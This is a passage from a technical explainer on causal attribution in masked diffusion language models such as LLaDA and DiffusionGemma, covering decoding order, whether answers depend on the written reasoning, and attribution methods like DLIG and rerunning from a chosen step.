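$$\sum_k \sum_{i \in C_k} \log p(y_i \mid x, z_k)$$

This sum applies to one run. It isn't the log probability of the text, because the sampler can produce the same text by filling positions in other orders, each with its own sum. Even four tokens have 75 possible orders if the sampler can fill several positions at once.

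In the earlier example, LLaDA wrote "It is Paris." by committing "Paris" first, then the full stop, then "It" and "is" together. The table compares the possible causes in that run with those in an autoregressive model that writes the same sentence.

| Token | Possible causes, autoregressive model | Possible causes, LLaDA in this run |
|---|---|---|
| It | the prompt | the prompt, "Paris", the full stop |
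| is | the prompt, "It" | the prompt, "Paris", the full stop |
| Paris | the prompt, "It", "is" | the prompt |
| . | the prompt, "It", "is", "Paris" | the prompt, "Paris" |

A method that tests the tokens to the left of "Paris" in the finished sentence would include "It" and "is", which weren't on the canvas when the sampler committed "Paris". It would probably attribute some influence to them anyway, because "Paris" is a likely word after "It is".

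LLaDA's rejected predictions disappear from the canvas, but they still influence the text through the sampler, which uses their confidence to help decide which predictions to keep. If the model had been more confident about "is" than about "Paris" at the first step, the sampler would have kept "is" first, and "is" could then have been a cause of "Paris".

DiffusionGemma has no fixed list of tokens until its canvas is finished. A word can affect its neighbours before another word replaces it, and the self-conditioning vectors pass on the probabilities of words that never appear on the canvas.

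### Direct and total effects

Suppose a user tells LLaDA that a bridge's weight limit is 15 tonnes, asks whether a 12-tonne lorry may cross, and requests the answer before the reason. LLaDA fills in the reason first, then "Yes" to its left, with a probability of 0.8. A researcher changes 15 to 10 in the prompt to find out how much the answer depends on the limit. These numbers are invented.

| What the researcher does | Reason on the canvas | Probability of "Yes" |
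|---|---|---|
| leaves the prompt alone | 12 is below the limit of 15 | 0.8 |
| changes the limit, keeps the reason | 12 is below the limit of 15 | 0.7 |
| changes the limit, reruns the denoising | 12 is above the limit of 10 | 0.2 |

The direct effect of the change is 0.1, because the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7 when the other tokens stay as they were. The total effect is 0.6, because it falls to 0.2 when the model writes its reason again. The difference of 0.5 passes through the reason. If $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts and $r$ and $r'$ the reasons they lead to, then

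$$\underbrace{p(\text{Yes} \mid x, r) - p(\text{Yes} \mid x', r')}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{p(\text{Yes} \mid x, r) - p(\text{Yes} \mid x', r)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{p(\text{Yes} \mid x', r) - p(\text{Yes} \mid x', r')}_{\text{through the reason}}$$

Measuring only the direct effect correctly shows that the model took the limit mostly from its own reason when it filled in "Yes", but this does not mean that the limit in the prompt hardly matters.

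An autoregressive model that writes its reason first would show the same gap between direct and total effects, and the researcher would know from the text order that the reason could affect the answer. In LLaDA, whether it could depends on the order in which the sampler commits tokens in that run. If the sampler had committed "Yes" before the reason, the reason couldn't have affected the answer, and the direct and total effects would have been equal.

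Total effects are harder to measure because a rerun can change the decoding order or the length of the answer, so "Yes" may end up at another position or not appear at all. Counting how many finished answers contain "Yes" over many runs is safer. If the sampler is random, that count should be compared with reruns of the unchanged prompt.

Nguyen prefers to keep the original output and recompute its probability under the changed prompt, and treats regenerating the output as a different question. In the bridge example, this test would show that the old reason had become unlikely, but not that the model would now answer "No".

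### Later words that come first

Engels and colleagues collected cases in which DiffusionGemma worked out later parts of the canvas before earlier ones. In one, they asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and to put the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, its top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps it finished the reasoning, which included the square roots of the two endpoints, and its top prediction changed to 8, with much higher confidence.

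Engels and colleagues call 9 incorrect, but it is the right count if 400, the square of 20, is included along with the eight squares of 21 to 28. So the model may have changed whether it counted the endpoint, rather than corrected a bad guess. Either way, an autoregressive model could not have changed the number after writing the reasoning.

In other runs, the correction didn't happen. The model settled on an early answer and the words around it, and the reasoning came too late to change them. Engels and colleagues call this "lock-in". It was common when a different answer would have shifted all the following words by one position, though it also happened when no shift was needed.

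DiffusionGemma wrote code in a similar order. When it wrote a Python function, it started with the function's name and the markers around the code, then wrote the main loop, and only then filled in the variables and comments that appear above the loop. The loop may therefore have caused a line above it, such as the one that sets a counter to zero.

DiffusionGemma also estimates the length of its answer very early. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it was nearly certain after one step that every position beyond about the 55th would be padding, and the answer came to 50 tokens. If $p_i$ is the probability of padding at position $i$, the expected length is

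$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

For example, if the padding probabilities at four positions are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the expected length is 2.5. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences they asked for, this estimate followed the final length closely. The request is a strong clue to the length, so the estimate doesn't show that the model has planned what to say. But the expected length does limit the choice of words, and no visible word contains that information.

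The "Gold" sequences from the previous section are even harder for attribution, because a method that scores only words in the finished text can't credit the 3 that "Gold" replaced. In some runs "Gold" never rose above second or third place, which Engels and colleagues think may also be lock-in.

### Snapshots and the process between them

These cases show why Engels and colleagues separate variable transparency, which concerns snapshots such as the canvas at step 6, from algorithmic transparency, which concerns the process between snapshots. In an autoregressive model, the snapshots show much of the process, because when the model picks a token, all the text that could have influenced it is already there, in order. On a diffusion canvas, many predictions change at the same step, and any of them might have depended on any part of the previous state.

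The snapshots of the squares example fit at least two accounts. The model may have used the finished reasoning to correct its answer, or it may have counted the squares internally at the answer's position, without using the reasoning it was also filling in. The order of events can rule out some causes, since reasoning that appears after the answer changes can't have caused the change, but it can't confirm a cause. Confirming one would require altering the reasoning at step 6, continuing the denoising from there, and checking whether the answer still became 8.

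### How much left-to-right order remains?

If DiffusionGemma mostly filled its canvas from left to right, methods that consider only tokens to the left would often be good enough. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded the step at which the sampler first accepted each token, across 600 generations. It compared these steps with text order using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for strict left-to-right order and about 0 for no preference.

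| Task | Correlation with text order | Pairs of tokens first accepted at the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 28% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 11% |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 50% |
| Completing Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 49% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 72% |

For comparison, a model that wrote blocks of 16 tokens strictly from left to right would score about 0.95 on the tasks with longer outputs. DiffusionGemma has a moderate preference for text order, except on JSON, where the required format determines much of what goes where.

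The order is limited evidence about causes because some pairs have no order, including nearly three quarters of all pairs on JSON (last column). Accepted positions can also lose that status later. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 such cases, and only 220 of the 600 generations had none. They report that the preference for text order holds in those 220 as well.

The study that moved probes and steering directions from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma compared tasks that call for different orders: science questions, poems, and problems whose reasoning the model had to present in reverse. The canvas settled in an order that followed the logic of the task, but with a general bias towards left to right. DiffusionGemma may have inherited this bias from Gemma 4, or it may have learned it during diffusion training, because writers often introduce things before using them.

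### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

When a canvas shows reasoning followed by an answer, a reader can't tell which the model generated first. Given a question and its answer, a masked diffusion model can even sample good reasoning to go between them, which *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) presents as a benefit. Convincing reasoning is therefore no evidence that the model used it to reach the answer.

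The paper that moved probes and steering directions from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma also tested whether DiffusionGemma's answers depend on the reasoning it writes. For puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, counting problems, hard arithmetic and multi-step problems, the paper replaced a share of the reasoning tokens with random ones, kept those in place at every step, and counted how often the answer changed. On harder problems, the answer changed more often and settled later in denoising. The answer settled before the reasoning on problems where random tokens rarely changed the answer, and after the reasoning where they often did.

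The pattern makes sense, and random tokens are a fair way to damage the text because DiffusionGemma trained on canvases full of them. But the model may have needed the reasoning even when the answer doesn't change. If the test held only the tokens fixed, the model could still predict the original reasoning at the damaged positions and pass those predictions on through the self-conditioning vectors. The results are also correlations across problems, so difficulty could explain both the late answers and their sensitivity to damage.

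LLaDA has no such vectors, so the order in which it commits tokens is stronger evidence of which tokens caused which. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had LLaDA and Dream solve competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and let them commit tokens anywhere on the canvas. With a canvas of 512 tokens, LLaDA committed the answer before the middle of its reasoning in 73.9% of responses. On canvases of 256 and 512 tokens, LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 committed 77% to 84% of the reasoning after the answer, so those reasoning tokens can't have caused the answer, even if they support it.

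On a canvas of 1,024 tokens, the share written after the answer fell to 2% for LLaDA and 6% for LLaDA 1.5. Dream's share was 1% or 2% at every length, so the share isn't a fixed property of masked diffusion models. Dream's low figures are consistent with its tendency to be most confident about the earliest masked positions, which may come from the autoregressive model used to initialize it.

Yeom and colleagues then tested whether earlier access to the reasoning would have helped. They gave the models four-option math questions with 280 masked positions for reasoning and one for the answer. In one condition, the sampler could not fill the answer position until about halfway through sampling. In another, it could not fill a reasoning position that would normally have been filled at about the same time as the answer.

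| | No delay | One reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

All three models did better when they had written more of the reasoning before answering, so they can use that reasoning. The matched delay is a good control because it shows that holding back an arbitrary token doesn't have the same effect. But in this format even Dream committed its answer very early, which it hadn't done on MATH-500. The layout of the answer matters, so a result from one layout may not apply to another.

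Fact-checking gave the opposite result. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had LLaDA use supplied evidence to judge whether real-world claims were true and write a short justification. LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when prompted to write the justification first. When Devasier blocked the verdict until 90% of the justification was written, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. LLaDA often had the right verdict early and reversed it as it generated more text.

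In both studies, reasoning on the canvas affects the answer, but the results differ on whether it helps. That probably depends on how good the reasoning is. A calculation supplies steps that the answer needs, while LLaDA's justifications were only about 48 tokens long and sometimes contained invented facts. Devasier's longest delay was also much longer than Yeom and colleagues', although accuracy had already dropped to 79.2% when the verdict had to wait for half the justification.

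Devasier also inserted wrong verdicts and let LLaDA write the justification around them. In 56% of cases the justification failed to support the correct verdict, mostly because of faulty logic or made-up facts. In the other 44% it supported the correct verdict despite the wrong one beside it. With LLaDA's justifications in place and the verdict masked again, LLaDA chose the right verdict 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% with human-written ones. If it had relied only on its justifications, it would have scored about 44%, so it seems to have used the evidence in the prompt too.

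Devasier concludes that verdicts depend causally on the justification. That is true when the justification is already there, but in an ordinary run the model settles on the verdict first. The test therefore shows how a justification can affect a verdict, but not whether it does so in ordinary runs.

"Settles" can also mean either that the top prediction stops changing or that the sampler commits it. In *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, Kim and Choi (2026) measured both in LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about images. On one benchmark, its final answer became the stable top prediction at step 6.4 of 64 on average, but the sampler committed it at step 23.7. When the prediction became stable, 89.4% of the canvas before the answer was still unwritten.

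That figure fell to 1.7% when the model used blocks of 8 tokens instead of a single block of 128. The model couldn't fill the answer's position until it had finished the earlier blocks, and Kim and Choi had no recorded prediction there before then. The two figures therefore reflect the decoding schedule at least as much as the model. Also, a prediction that never changed might have changed if the reasoning had gone differently, since we can only tell afterwards that it was stable.

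Diffusion and autoregressive models can both reach an answer before they finish generating. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) reports that LLaDA and Dream can get up to 99% of answers right with half their denoising steps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that autoregressive reasoning models often reach a stable answer well before they stop reasoning. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Unlike in a diffusion model, though, the early reasoning in an autoregressive model comes before the answer, so a reader can tell which text could have influenced the answer.

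### Attribution methods made for diffusion models

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, introduced a gradient method, DLIG, that gives separate scores for each layer and denoising step. At step $t$ it compares a layer's activations with the prompt visible, $a$, and with the prompt masked, $a'$. It averages the gradient of a score $F_t$ along the line between them, much as EAP-IG does for connections:

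$$\text{DLIG}_t = (a - a') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and $F_t$ is usually the log probability of the generated tokens. A token's score is the sum of the entries at its position. The scores at all positions add up to the difference that the prompt makes to $F_t$.

The generated tokens stay fixed in both cases, so DLIG measures a direct effect at one step. In the bridge example, it would miss any effect the weight limit had through the reason. By default, it also scores tokens already on the canvas. The model receives such a token as input while assigning it a probability, so the prompt has less effect on that probability.

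Aswal and Hudelot tested DLIG on a 355-million-parameter diffusion model converted from GPT-2. One task was to follow a chain of facts about imaginary creatures ("Every yerpus is a zumpus") and choose between two categories. DLIG gave higher scores to the facts on the correct chain, to about the same degree whether or not the model answered correctly. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the right facts even when it answers wrongly.

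Matching names could be a simpler explanation for the high scores. The researchers scored the sentence with the correct category against the same sentence with the wrong one, and the last fact on the correct chain contains the correct category's name. That match could produce high scores for the last fact in both groups, and the scores did rise towards the end of the chain. The random facts they used for comparison would usually lack that name, so off-chain facts that contain it would be a better comparison.

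Aswal and Hudelot may also have used too few points to approximate the integral. They used 12, but their reported check that the scores add up correctly used 200 to 1,000. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients, the original version of the method, to Steerling-8B, another masked diffusion model. With 8 points, the sum of the scores was off from the true total by 72% to 88%, and with 2,048 points it was still off by 13% for one version of the model. DLIG's error could be much smaller, since the models and baselines differ.

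Ablation, which removes a token and measures the change, suits masked diffusion models in one respect. Replacing a word with a mask gives LLaDA the kind of input it was trained on, whereas deleting a word from an autoregressive model's prompt can leave an odd sentence. The extra masks change LLaDA's internal estimate of how far denoising has progressed, but this should matter little when only one or two words are masked.

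Ablation fails when two words supply the same clue. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 with either word or both, and 0.2 with neither. Removing one word changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values solve this by averaging a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added. Each word contributes 0.6 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each scores 0.3. The exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of the tokens, so for a long prompt researchers would have to sample subsets. No one seems to have published a Shapley method designed for diffusion language models.

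Rerunning from a chosen step comes closest to measuring total effects. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, used it to find the steps at which answers go wrong. They studied a common sampler that commits every prediction above 90% confidence or, if there are none, uses a fallback rule that commits the most confident one. They took answers that were wrong with this sampler but right when the same model wrote from left to right, and found the first step at which the two runs differed. They then changed only that step and let the sampler continue.

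This repaired the answer more often than changing a similar earlier step did. Across four models, including LLaDA, the fallback rule made 11% to 35% of all commits but started 61% to 72% of these avoidable failures. Committing an end-of-text marker too early did the most damage, because the rest of the answer then had to fit before it. A fallback step commits exactly one token, so in these cases the method identifies a responsible token as well as a step.

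The method needs a successful run to compare with, so it can explain some failures but not why a correct answer was correct. Engels and colleagues suggest a more general version that would resample many times from intermediate denoising steps to see which steps matter most. They list it as an open problem, along with patching activations from one step into another.

None of these methods has yet passed a test in which researchers knew the true cause of each token in advance. Aswal and Hudelot describe DLIG's scores as hypotheses for other experiments to confirm. Their checks show that the code follows the formula, not that the highest-scoring words are the causes. Catruna and Radoi's small models could provide a first test, because the circuit in those models fills a mask by copying a word from a known place. Testing total effects would require a harder case, where the cause acts through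 a word that the model writes and later replaces, like the 3 behind "Gold".
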